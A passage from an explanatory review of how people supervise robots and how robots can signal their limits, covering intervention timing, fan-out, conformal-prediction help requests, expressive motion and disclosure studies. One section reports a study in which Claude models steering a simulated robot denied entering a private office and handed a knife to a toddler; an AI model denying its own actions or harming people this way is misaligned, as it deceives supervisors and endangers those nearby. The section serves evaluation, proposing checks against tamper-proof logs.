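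People made an average of 12.5 needless interventions per trial when the robots turned at the last safe moment, 7.3 when the robots turned at the point where that person tended to intervene, and 4.7 when the robots stayed well clear of every obstacle. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. A robot that turns early takes a longer route, but its supervisor can see sooner that it has detected the obstacle. Although people interrupted the robots less, their trust ratings did not reliably improve.

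### How novices and experienced operators time their help

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared people with different amounts of experience. In the study, 27 staff and doctoral students supervised a tracked robot in four simulated tunnels as it tried to explore as much of each tunnel as possible in a limited time. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics or AI but were new to the simulator, and five were experienced. They watched a map and the camera feeds, and could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to.

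The researchers recorded the robot's run in advance, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. Each tunnel included a failure, such as a dead end or a slope the robot couldn't climb, and the researchers set the baseline time for an intervention at ten seconds after the robot got stuck. The simulation stopped when a person placed a waypoint. The researchers later ran it forward to see how much more ground the robot would have covered.

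Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who waited until closer to the planned failure. Robots helped by intermediate or experienced operators went on to explore more than robots left alone. Those helped by novices did not do significantly better than robots left alone, and some did worse. Novices often pointed the waypoint in an unhelpful direction, and in the first tunnel both novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage. Yet among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediates 4.2.

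In terms of the cost rule, the novices' main problem may have been a low q. Someone whose help rarely works should seldom step in, however good she is at spotting trouble. Help can also turn a success into a failure, which the simple rule ignores. If this happens with probability h, the threshold becomes

(C + hL)/((q + h)L).

For the nurse at the lift, a 5% chance of spoiling a good run raises the threshold from 11% to 16%.

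This risk appeared in the third tunnel. The robot had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few people noticed the bad choice and corrected it, and the robot covered more ground on its own than with people's help.

The cues people described help explain why they missed it. Novices looked for obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped, was close to a wall or had gone back over old ground. Experienced operators paid more attention to whether the robot was exploring efficiently, and gave it time to recover. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. This rule is sensible, but it comes from one person and is not a general finding.

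The differences between the groups are less certain than they look, because the analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent even though each person contributed four, and only five experienced operators took part. Each person could intervene only once per tunnel, so intervening early meant giving up the chance to help later. This made waiting more worthwhile than it would be on a hospital ward. The study also can't measure sensitivity, because every tunnel contained a planned failure and there were no trouble-free runs in which to count false alarms.

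A small study of robot arms also suggests that people respond to a lack of progress. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight people supervise a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. A separately trained model estimated, at each moment, how close the arm was to success and how good its latest action was. The quality of the latest action was almost the same whether or not people stepped in, but progress had typically levelled off or reversed in the period before they did.

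Stalling is a good cue to intervene in the case of a cabinet outside a lift, but it will not reveal a robot that is driving to the wrong ward. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the tunnel study, describes a simple alert system that covers both cases. It calls the operator if the robot moves less than four centimetres in 12 seconds, or if it explores no new ground for ten seconds while moving. The paper's main proposal is a robot that learns when to ask for help, based on its chances of making progress alone and how useful a person's help is likely to be. These roughly correspond to p and q.

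People may also see a failure and do nothing. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes a service robot that people could correct by pressing one button. They pressed it eight times in 50 tasks, and some didn't press it even when the robot failed. Pressing a button takes almost no effort, so under the cost rule even a small chance of failure would have justified it. These people were watching the robot closely at an event, and the researchers expect that people who aren't watching all the time would catch fewer failures.

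### Attention divided among several robots

A supervisor with several robots can't watch each of them until its last useful moment. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed ways to measure how many she can handle. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time it takes to get the robot going again. The number of robots one person can operate, called fan-out, is then

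(interaction effort + neglect time)/interaction effort.

If a cabinet runs for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of help, one person could in theory look after ten of them.

Olsen and Wood (2004) tested a version of this formula in *Fan-out*, using simulated robots searching a maze. Groups of eight people competed for prizes, each with 18 robots available. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving usefully at any time.

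| Type of robot | Obstacles on 35% of the maze | Obstacles on 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once, depended on the surroundings as well as the robot, so a manufacturer's figure for an empty corridor would be of little use on a crowded ward. It also depended on trust. When Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving robots to run alone, they got much longer times than in actual use. In actual use, people saw dead ends coming and redirected robots early. They also often gave the robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them to deal with small problems. Under-reliance can therefore reduce the number of robots a person can manage, even if the robots are capable.

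Adding robots also makes each interaction longer, because the supervisor must work out which robot needs attention and remember what it was doing. The simulated robots never crashed, so there was no penalty for responding late. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *ON THE REDEFINITION OF FAN OUT METRIC FOR HUMAN ROBOT INTERACTIONS*, object that the fan-out measure assumes ideal conditions and leaves out false alarms.

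Robots can wait a long time for help even when their operator's average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) used measurements from single robot arms to estimate that one operator overseeing ten of them would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. If calls for help come at random, then at the upper figure roughly three in ten will come while the operator is busy with another robot. The paper cautions that its averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

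In a hospital, such waits could easily last past the point when help is useful. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) reports a simulation in which robots needed staff to load them, receive deliveries, clean them and sometimes rescue them. Staff support rose from about 29 minutes a day with one robot to between 96 and 100 with four, on a standardised scale. With two robots, the average wait for support was 1.9 or 2.8 minutes, depending on how the system assigned deliveries. A nurse who arrives two minutes after the lift doors open is too late to help the robot catch that lift, but she can still put it in the next one.

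According to *Attune* (2026), remote operators of pavement delivery robots and similar machines either watch the camera feeds continuously or respond only to alerts. Responding only to alerts lets one person cover more robots, but the operator then has no independent evidence about a robot that hasn't sent an alert, so she will miss any failure it doesn't report.

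## How a robot can state its limits

Alerting a remote operator is one of several ways to state a robot's limits. These ways differ in when people receive the information and how narrowly it applies. Some information comes from the maker before anyone has switched the robot on. The table shows how each kind of statement might look for the delivery cabinet.

| Kind of statement | When people receive it | Example |
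|---|---|---|
| General warning | Before use | A leaflet warns that the robot may have trouble with lifts |
| Reliability figure | Before use | The robot boards 75% of lifts unaided |
| Examples of likely failures | Before use | A video shows the robot stuck outside a full lift |
| Spoken account of abilities | At the start, or after a problem | "I can carry samples, but I can't open doors" |
| Confidence display | During the task | A light turns amber as the robot nears a full lift |
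| Request for help | During the task | "Which laboratory do you mean?" |
| Motion showing a failed attempt | Once the robot is stuck | The robot strains towards the lift without entering |

A standing disclosure is anything people receive once, before they use the robot, while a run-time signal is anything the robot communicates during the task. A spoken account can be either.

A maker can print "This robot may make mistakes" without testing anything, because it is true of every robot. Somebody has to count failures before the maker can say that the robot fails on one lift ride in four. A robot that asks for help at one lift but not at the next has to distinguish hard situations from easy ones while it is in them. A more specific statement is more useful to a nurse who is deciding whether to get up and help, but it can also be wrong in more ways.

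### Asking for help when several actions seem right

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask. It is meant for robots that use a language model to choose their next step. In one of their examples, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. A language model may confidently choose the wrong one. KnowNo works in four steps:

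1. The language model receives a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers its own multiple-choice question, and the software records the probability it gives to each letter.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and she stops the robot if the right option is missing.

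The letters avoid the need to rely on the probability that a language model gives to a whole sentence, which depends heavily on the sentence's length and is therefore a poor measure of the model's confidence in the plan.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases with known answers. Suppose a hospital has nine past instructions to its delivery cabinet, and a nurse has marked the correct next step for each. The model gave those correct steps probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Subtracting each from 1 gives a "nonconformity score", which is high when the model thought the right answer unlikely. With N past cases and an accepted error rate of ε, the software finds the score in position

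(N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up,

counting from the smallest. If the hospital accepts an error rate of 20%, this is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-smallest score is 0.70, so the threshold is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

A nurse tells the robot cabinet to take some samples to the laboratory. The model gives 0.48 to the blood laboratory, 0.37 to microbiology and very little to anything else. Both laboratories pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one she means. If she had named the blood laboratory and the model had given it 0.85, the robot would have set off without asking.

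If the new instruction comes from the same mix as the old ones, then when all ten scores are ranked, its score is equally likely to land in any of the ten places. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the right step passes the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly off.

### What the guarantee covers

In general, the options include the right step with probability at least 1 − ε. This is an average over all the sets of past cases the hospital might have collected, and the one set it has may be unrepresentative. With nine cases and a target of 80%, about one set in 100 would give a true rate below 46%. With 400 cases and a target of 85%, about one set in 100 would give a true rate below about 81%.

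Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate to a stricter level than their target. They accept a chance δ that their set of N past cases is an unlucky one. Otherwise, the true rate is at least the δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − v and v, where v is (N + 1) times the error rate used in calibration, rounded down. They use 400 cases and set δ to 1%, so they would have to calibrate for about 89% to be 99% sure of reaching 85%. Labelling 400 cases took them about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, which a hospital could manage.

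Longer tasks need a further adjustment, because if each of ten steps had an independent 85% chance of being right, the whole task would go right only about 20% of the time. Ren and colleagues treat each past task as a single case and score it by the lowest probability the model assigned to the right answer at any step. They apply the resulting threshold at every step, and the guarantee then covers the whole task. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of past tasks, the robot completes at least a share 1 − ε of new tasks.

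This guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same mix as past ones, the model receives an accurate text description of the scene, the robot can physically carry out the step, and the person answers correctly. It doesn't cover a robotic cabinet that picks the right laboratory but gets stuck at the lift.

In tests on real robots, a wheeled robot with an arm fetched and threw away things in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. A fixed arm sorted toy food over several steps, with a target of 75%.

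| | Right plan | Task completed | Robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, with KnowNo | 87% | 76% | in 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | never |
| Sorting food, with KnowNo | 76% | 74% | in 92% of tasks |
| Sorting food, never asking | 41% | 38% | never |

Asking for help made both robots much more successful. In the kitchen, the share of tasks completed was 11 points lower than the share of plans that were right, because of failures the robot had no way of asking about. The robots asked very often, but the researchers had deliberately made many instructions ambiguous, so people giving ordinary instructions might hear fewer questions. A simpler method that used the model's probabilities without adjusting them asked in 81% of kitchen tasks to get the same share of plans right.

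When Ren and colleagues switched to an older model, GPT-3.5, in a test without the physical robot, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% but requests for help rose to 86%. A poor planner can meet the guarantee by requesting help nearly every time. Under the cost rule for interventions, a nurse might do better to push such a robot herself.

The guarantee also gives little information about how often the robot is wrong when it doesn't ask for help. In the kitchen, the robot's plan was wrong in 13 of 100 tasks, and it didn't ask in 33. The guarantee would still hold if all 13 errors were among those 33, which would make the robot wrong in 39% of the tasks where it didn't ask. That is the worst case, but when the robot doesn't ask, a nurse has to judge whether its plan is right.

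The average can also hide differences between situations, as it did with corridors and lifts. Suppose 80% of instructions name a room and 20% are vague, and the right step is among the options in 95% of the named cases but only 45% of the vague ones. The overall rate is the promised 85%. If temporary staff arrive who give vague instructions half the time, the rate drops to 70%, and nothing alerts anyone to the change.

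The assumption that fails here is exchangeability, which requires old and new cases to be alike enough that their order carries no information. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that this assumption is less plausible when a robot takes a series of actions. Ren and colleagues handle the dependence between steps by calibrating on whole tasks, but these can change too, for example when a ward moves to another floor.

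### Later versions of the method

Conformal prediction keeps the average number of options small, provided the model's probabilities are about right. But the robot still interrupts the nurse when it offers two options instead of four. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the language model to reduce the share of steps at which the robot needs a person's help, then calibrates it in the usual way. It reports substantially fewer requests for help than with other retraining methods.

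Other work changes what the robot does with its uncertainty. The 2026 survey describes a method that separates ambiguity from difficulty. A cabinet that can't determine which laboratory the nurse means needs an answer from her, while one that may not fit into a crowded lift needs a push or the next lift, so the same "please help" would not work well for both. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) adds learning as a third option besides acting and asking. *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to navigation from written directions and camera images, which is closer to a delivery robot's work than sorting toy food.

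KnowNo's experiments tested the robot but not the people supervising it. Ren and colleagues assumed that the person always answers faithfully, and in the food-sorting task they simulated a person who likes eggs and fruit and dislikes doughnuts. A nurse who is asked a question on two out of three deliveries might start choosing whichever option comes first. The guarantee would then fail, even though the robot had asked at the right times.

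### Motion that shows a failed attempt

When a robot gets stuck, people nearby may not know what it was trying to do or why it stopped. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes how a robot arm could show both by moving. When people try to lift a box that is too heavy, their elbows and shoulders rise while their hands stay in place. Kwon and colleagues wanted software to find the equivalent movement for any robot arm and any task of this type.

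Say the robot has gripped a cup that it can't lift. The gripper is stuck at the failure point, x_f, and should have reached a point above it, x_d. The software looks for the movement ξ, a sequence of arm positions ξ₀ to ξ_T, that minimises

c(ξ) + (1/λ) Σ ‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖²,

on the condition that the gripper stays at x_f throughout and the robot hits nothing. The sum penalises jerky movement, and λ sets how much smoothness counts. The cost c is low when the rest of the robot does what the gripper can't. It adds up, for the base, elbow and shoulder, the quantity

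−‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖ (cos θ)ᵏ,

where v₁ is how far and in which direction that part moves, v₂ is the movement from x_f to x_d that the gripper should have made, and θ is the angle between them. Large movements in the right direction give the lowest cost. The exponent k controls how strictly direction counts. With k = 3, an elbow that rises vertically scores eight times as well as one that moves equally far at 60 degrees to the vertical. With k = 1, it scores only twice as well.

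The cost function that worked makes the rest of the robot imitate the gripper, so the elbow goes up in a failed lift and the whole robot leans towards the shelf in a failed push. Two other cost functions, though more obvious, gave worse results. Copying the joint angles of a successful lift made the elbow go down, and moving each part of the arm as it would move in a successful push made the robot swing to the left. After the attempt, the robot returns to where it got stuck and repeats the attempt twice. In preliminary tests with 60 people each, viewers found the goal and the cause of the failure clearer when the robot repeated the attempt, and when the attempt was faster than the return.

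In the main test, 120 online participants watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new motion. The others saw the robot back away and return to the point of failure three times, which was the existing method for generating such a signal automatically. When participants ranked four possible goals, 95% of those who saw the new motion put the right one first, compared with 60% of the others. The improvement was greatest for pushing. It was smaller for lifting, since a hand around a cup already suggests that goal.

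People had more trouble identifying the cause. With the better motion, the true cause rose from an average rank of 3.0 to 2.0 out of five, so it still typically came second. One alternative was that the robot wasn't strong enough, which is hard to tell apart from the cup being too heavy and would probably lead to the same kind of help.

When participants compared the two robots, they rated the expressive one as more trustworthy and were more willing to help it and work with it, although both had failed at the same task. Kwon and colleagues hoped that people who understand a failure would judge the robot's other abilities more accurately, but they didn't measure this. The extra trust makes sense if participants meant that the expressive robot would be easier to work with, but they had no reason to believe it could lift more.

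The method covers only failures in which the gripper can't move any further. It can't show that a robot has failed to see a glass door or doesn't know its own location, and a wheeled cabinet couldn't use it because it has no elbow. Still, backing off and trying again was the less informative motion in this experiment, which is some evidence that ward staff could misread a cabinet moving back and forth outside a lift.

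### Showing people the situations that matter

A maker who wants to warn people about a robot before they use it can't show them everything it might do. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing only the situations in which the choice of action matters a great deal. Their proposal is for robots that have learned a policy, which is a set of rules for choosing an action in each situation.

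A robot trained by trial and error often learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, which estimates how well things will turn out. A situation is critical if

the highest Q(s, a) − the average Q(s, a) > t,

where t is a threshold that the designer picks. In other words, acting at random would be much worse than acting well. Suppose the cabinet has learned these values.

| | Keep going | Slow down | Stop | Highest minus average |
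|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Patient stepping out of a doorway | −40 | −20 | 9 | 26 |

With a threshold of 5, only the patient in the doorway is critical. The training method must encourage the robot to vary its actions where the choice makes little difference. Otherwise the robot may settle on one action in each situation, and a related test, based on how strongly the policy prefers one action, would mark every situation as critical.

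A nurse would review the critical situations and what the robot does in each. If it does something wrong, she can refuse to use it. If she accepts it, she should leave it alone in the situations she has seen it handle correctly, and take over in any she considers critical that were missing from the robot's list. Huang and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that treats a pedestrian as critical on a crossing but not elsewhere on the road. A passenger who noticed this would know to be ready to take over when a pedestrian is on the road away from a crossing.

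People have to infer from the list of critical situations where the robot will fail, sometimes from what the list omits, and the first experiment suggests that this is hard. Seventy-two people judged a robot player of Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Some saw a correct list. Others saw a list with an omission, an unnecessary entry or a wrong action, and a comparison group learned only that the robot won 95% of its games. Everyone then looked at six moments in a game and decided whether to take over.

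A wrong action clearly lowered people's trust in the robot and their willingness to use it, but omissions did not. People who saw a list with an omission or an unnecessary entry took over somewhat more often at the two moments that mattered, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11). The method needs supervisors to notice what a list leaves out, which may be harder in a hospital because it is much more complex than Pong.

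Almost half of the people who had seen the correct list still took over needlessly at a critical moment, although they had watched the robot deal with a similar one. They tended to do so less than people who knew only the 95% figure. This is evidence that well-chosen examples are more useful than a reliability figure, but it is modest because each group had only about 12 people. Huang and colleagues also ran a study with policies that a computer had learned, and concluded that people who saw critical situations developed more appropriate trust than people who simply watched the robot for a while.

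### Explaining abilities at the start or after a problem

A robot in a hospital lobby has to explain itself as it goes along, because visitors won't study a list of situations before they speak to it. Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, compared two points at which a robot could do this. In a kitchen laboratory set up as a restaurant, 120 people each had three conversations with ARI, a humanoid robot 1.6 metres tall that seated them and took their orders. The analysis covers 113 of the participants.

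One version of the robot described its abilities and limits at the start. It said it would seat the guest and take the order, that it might have trouble understanding, and that the guest should then repeat the information. It added that it worked best if the guest kept to the flow of the conversation. Another version explained itself only when it detected a problem, by telling the guest what it had heard and what it had expected. The baseline version apologised and asked again.

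| | Baseline | Explained after problems | Explained at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (out of 5) | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Would use it again (out of 5) | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| Ease of use (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Trust in its performance (out of 7) | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.83 |
| Words per utterance, first conversation | 3.92 | 3.89 | 4.63 |

In a study by Reimann and colleagues, people enjoyed the robot that explained itself at the start more than the baseline robot. The paper also reports a significant difference in willingness to use the robot again, but the test statistic it gives, F = 1.48, is too small to support that, so the enjoyment result is safer to rely on. Trust hardly differed between the two robots, so admitting in advance that it might misunderstand didn't measurably reduce trust in the robot. The study can't show whether the admission made trust more accurate,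 because it didn't compare people's expectations with how often the robot understood them.

The warning did seem to affect how people spoke. They used longer sentences and fewer one-word answers, and more often explained what they wanted ("one of my friends is gluten-free and vegan") instead of naming a dish. Reimann and colleagues take this as confidence that the robot could follow ordinary conversation, which it could. That confidence would be surprising, because the robot had just asked people to stick to the script. People may instead have copied its longer opening speech, or relaxed because they knew what to do if something went wrong.

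Recordings of the five lowest-rated conversations from each group give some support to the second explanation. When the robot failed to hear them, people who had received the warning repeated themselves, often with visible frustration, while people with the baseline robot looked confused and waited. Four of the five conversations with the warning ended with the right order, compared with all five with the robot that explained problems afterwards and only two of the five with the baseline robot. Fifteen conversations are very few, and Reimann and colleagues picked them because they had gone badly. But repeating an order is a small intervention, and a person who knows what sort of failure to expect can make it sooner.

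The robot that waited for a problem could explain only the problems it detected, so if it heard nothing at all, it gave no explanation. It also explained things that didn't matter. When one guest asked it to be quick, the speech recogniser added the stray words "find 500", and the robot asked the guest to clarify them. It also happened to misunderstand people more often than the other robots did. In a sample of ten conversations from each group, it misunderstood people seven times, compared with three for the baseline and five for the robot with the opening speech. Its poor results may therefore be due more to mishearing than to the timing of its explanations.

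People with more experience of robots rated this version more highly, perhaps because they could use its explanations. For a visitor who meets a hospital robot once, a sentence or two at the start seems better, though a daily visitor would soon tire of it.

### Is the statement true?

Participants in the motion and Pong studies had good reason to believe what they saw, because the researchers had made sure it was true; the cup, for instance, really was too heavy. Outside an experiment, a robot has to diagnose itself and can get it wrong. An arm with a failing motor might conclude that the cup is too heavy and act out the attempt just as convincingly. The nurse would then empty the cup instead of calling a technician.

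A list of critical situations has the same weakness. It relies on values the robot has learned, so it is least reliable for unfamiliar situations, where people most need a warning. If the cabinet never encountered a staircase in training, it may not have learned that the top step is dangerous, and then the staircase won't be on its list.

Pagliarani and colleagues argue that engineers should check the confidence a robot displays against how often it is right, including in trials with noise, blocked views and conditions absent from its training. If a robotic cabinet predicts with 95% confidence that it will stay at least 20 centimetres from people, it should come closer in no more than ten of 200 trials. If it comes closer in 30, it is overconfident. A perfect result in an empty corridor at night would be weak evidence of how it behaves during visiting hours. This is a proposed test, and studies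 that measure how overconfident service robots become in unfamiliar surroundings are hard to find.

Asking a language model how sure it is doesn't reliably solve the problem. In simulated tests by Ren and colleagues, asking the model to list the options it considered possible did worst of all the methods compared. Asking it to state whether it was certain worked well at some levels of success, but this method could not be adjusted to reach a chosen level. KnowNo uses the probabilities behind the model's answer instead of the model's description of its own certainty. It corrects those probabilities with cases in which a person has supplied the correct answer.

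A robot may also make a statement that conflicts with the information it has. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. They did the work in a fellowship programme for researchers run by Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Each model responded to the scenarios as written hypotheticals and also while controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but when they controlled the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse.

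In one scenario, the robot entered a private office. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having gone in, though it knew or suspected that it had. In another scenario, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and they state that the figures don't reflect how often such failures would happen in real use. Running the office scenario another thousand times would make the figure for that office more precise, but it wouldn't show how often a hospital robot would misreport its route.

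The phrase "knowing or suspecting" also covers two kinds of false report, both of which mislead the supervisor. A model is lying if it knows its robot went into the office and says it didn't. A model that only suspects the robot went in may be confused about where it has been, but it still gives a flat denial when an honest answer would be "I may have". The two need different remedies, because better perception would help with the confusion but not with the lie.

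Anyone buying a robot would learn more about whether it admits mistakes from a physical trial than from written questions. If a hospital asked the model in writing whether it would admit to entering a patient's room by mistake, it would probably get a reassuring answer. In a trial, the hospital could send the robot into the wrong room, ask it afterwards where it had been, and compare the answer with a position log that the language model can't edit.

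## Does telling people a robot's limits change how they rely on it?

Even a true statement about a robot's limits helps only if somebody acts differently because of it. A leaflet that warns nurses about lifts, for example, can save a batch of samples only if a nurse gets through five steps:

1. She notices the warning and remembers it.
2. She believes it.
3. She recognises that it applies to the lift ride in front of her.
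4. She decides to help when she would otherwise have left the robot alone.
5. She gets there in time.

If nine nurses in ten get through each of the five steps, only 59% complete them all. If every nurse remembered the leaflet, this would rise only to 66%, because some would still fail at the other four steps.

A nurse who has never seen the leaflet may also help, because she can see that the robot is stuck. To measure what a warning adds, an experiment therefore needs a comparison group that didn't receive it. Most of the best-known experiments concern cars or decision aids, and some have no such group. A driver watching an automated car is in a similar position to a robot's supervisor, but she is already sitting at the controls and has fewer other duties than a nurse.

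### Remembering a limit

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down behind other vehicles. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of the same system. One description was correct, another left out the system's problems, and the third added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

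In Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, all three groups of drivers ended up with a similar understanding of the system. Problems they had read about but never experienced tended to disappear from that understanding. By the second drive, people who had read false warnings were already less alert in the situations those warnings described.

That was the right lesson for them, since the problems didn't exist. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, a road study by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, fifteen drivers read the owner's manual and then drove a real car along the same route ten times in two months. They also tended to forget limits they didn't meet on the road, which is more worrying because the manual was correct.

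It is hard to tell from a questionnaire about how a system works whether a driver has forgotten a limit or no longer believes it. Disbelief may be reasonable, depending on how often the problem is said to occur. Suppose a nurse reads in a leaflet that a robot fails to detect glass doors, then sees it pass 20 of them safely. If the robot really failed at one door in five, it would have only about a 1% chance of passing all 20, so she has good reason to doubt the warning. If it failed at one door in 200, the chance would be about 90%, so the 20 safe passes give her little reason to doubt it. Unless the leaflet includes a failure rate, she can't tell which case applies.

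Rare failures are therefore the hardest to warn people about. Staff will learn about a common failure by watching the robot, whatever is in the leaflet, but they may not see a rare one for months. The thesis recommends reminding drivers of limits periodically, perhaps on the car's display. That would help people who have forgotten the warning, but those who have stopped believing it would also need to know how rare the problem is.

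### Preparing for a known limit

The simulator experiment also provides some of the best evidence that disclosure works. The researchers counted how often people completed a visual task on a screen while driving. Drivers who expect trouble should turn to the screen less often. Drivers given the correct description did so when a situation arose that the system might not handle, whereas drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had met the problem once.

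Reading about a limit seems to have taught drivers what they would otherwise have learned from a failure. This matters most where the first failure could injure someone. However, looking away from a screen only prepares a driver to take over, and each group had only 17 people.

Disclosure also didn't reduce people's trust in the system. Trust grew steadily in the correctly informed group, even though they met the same problems as everyone else. Among drivers whose description omitted the problems, trust fell over the three drives and didn't recover. False warnings lowered trust at first, but it rose as drivers found that the problems they had been warned about didn't occur. A manufacturer that hides its robot's limits to encourage use could therefore increase under-reliance.

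*The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) measured whether 78 drivers took over from adaptive cruise control in a simulator. All of them learned how to operate the system, but only half received detailed information about what it could and couldn't do. On a test before the drive, the informed group scored 93% and the others 66%.

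The system failed to respond to a slow motorcycle, to roadworks and to a car positioned to one side of the lane. Informed drivers were more likely to switch it off for the motorcycle, but not for the other two. Among those who switched it off, informed drivers did so faster in all three situations and kept a greater distance. There were few collisions, with more in the less informed group.

In a fourth situation, the system did start to slow down behind a slow vehicle, and the informed drivers were again more likely to switch it off. If the system would have handled the situation, they didn't need to intervene. The information may therefore have made drivers more willing to take over in general, as well as quicker to recognise when they had to. That can be worthwhile in a car, where taking over is easy and a crash is serious, but it would be less so for a nurse who has to leave a patient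 to intervene.

The researchers assigned people to the two groups based on their answers to a screening questionnaire, so the groups also differed before they received any information. Some of the informed group's advantage could come from what its members already knew. The results fit the simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems, but they would be stronger evidence if the researchers had assigned people at random.

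### Believing that a robot may be wrong

Some statements of a robot's limits are much vaguer than a list of situations where it might fail. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), a robot told people that it was fallible and that the decisions were up to them, then gave them advice that was no better than chance.

Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children,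 and the damage from a drone strike.

The first experiment used 135 students, who met either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. The second used 423 people online.

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Right before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
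| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's body made little difference. The physical robot and the projection influenced the students equally, and online participants changed their answers 65% of the time even when a plain machine displayed its opinion as text.

It can be reasonable to defer to a robot when you are unsure. The people who changed their answers had rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who didn't. Online participants also rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. It usually makes sense to take advice from an adviser you believe is better at the task, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

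Participants also couldn't easily discover that the robot was guessing, because they never learned which answers were right. The robot disagreed with them in half the rounds, which is how often even a perfect robot would be expected to disagree with someone who was guessing. A participant who thought her own answers were guesses therefore had no reason to suspect it. But participants did better than guessing, so a perfect robot would have disagreed with the students in only about 28% of rounds and with the online participants in about 35%. People may have misjudged the robot partly because they underrated their own accuracy, which a statement about the robot wouldn't correct.

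The word "fallible" describes both a robot that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 50% of the time. To decide whether to follow a robot, a person needs to know whether it is more accurate than she is, so people could fully believe the general warning and still have no reason to change what they did. If the robot had said it was right on only half of such photographs, they would have had a clear reason to ignore it.

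Holbrook and colleagues gave everyone the warning, so their experiments can't show whether it reduced deference. Without it, perhaps 80% of answers would have changed. The experiments do show that much misplaced deference remained after a warning of this kind. Similarly, most people followed the laboratory's evacuation robot towards danger even though it had told them about its wrong turns.

One suggested remedy is to make people think before they receive advice, and this reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. In the drone task, however, people gave their own answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed.

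### When the robot explains where its information came from

In *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), 176 people watched a video of Furhat, a talking robot, and imagined they were its user. The robot said it was time to take a medicine at four o'clock, but the user remembered five o'clock. In one version, the robot simply repeated the time. In the other, it explained itself by citing a record of a change made from an iPad through the family's shared account.

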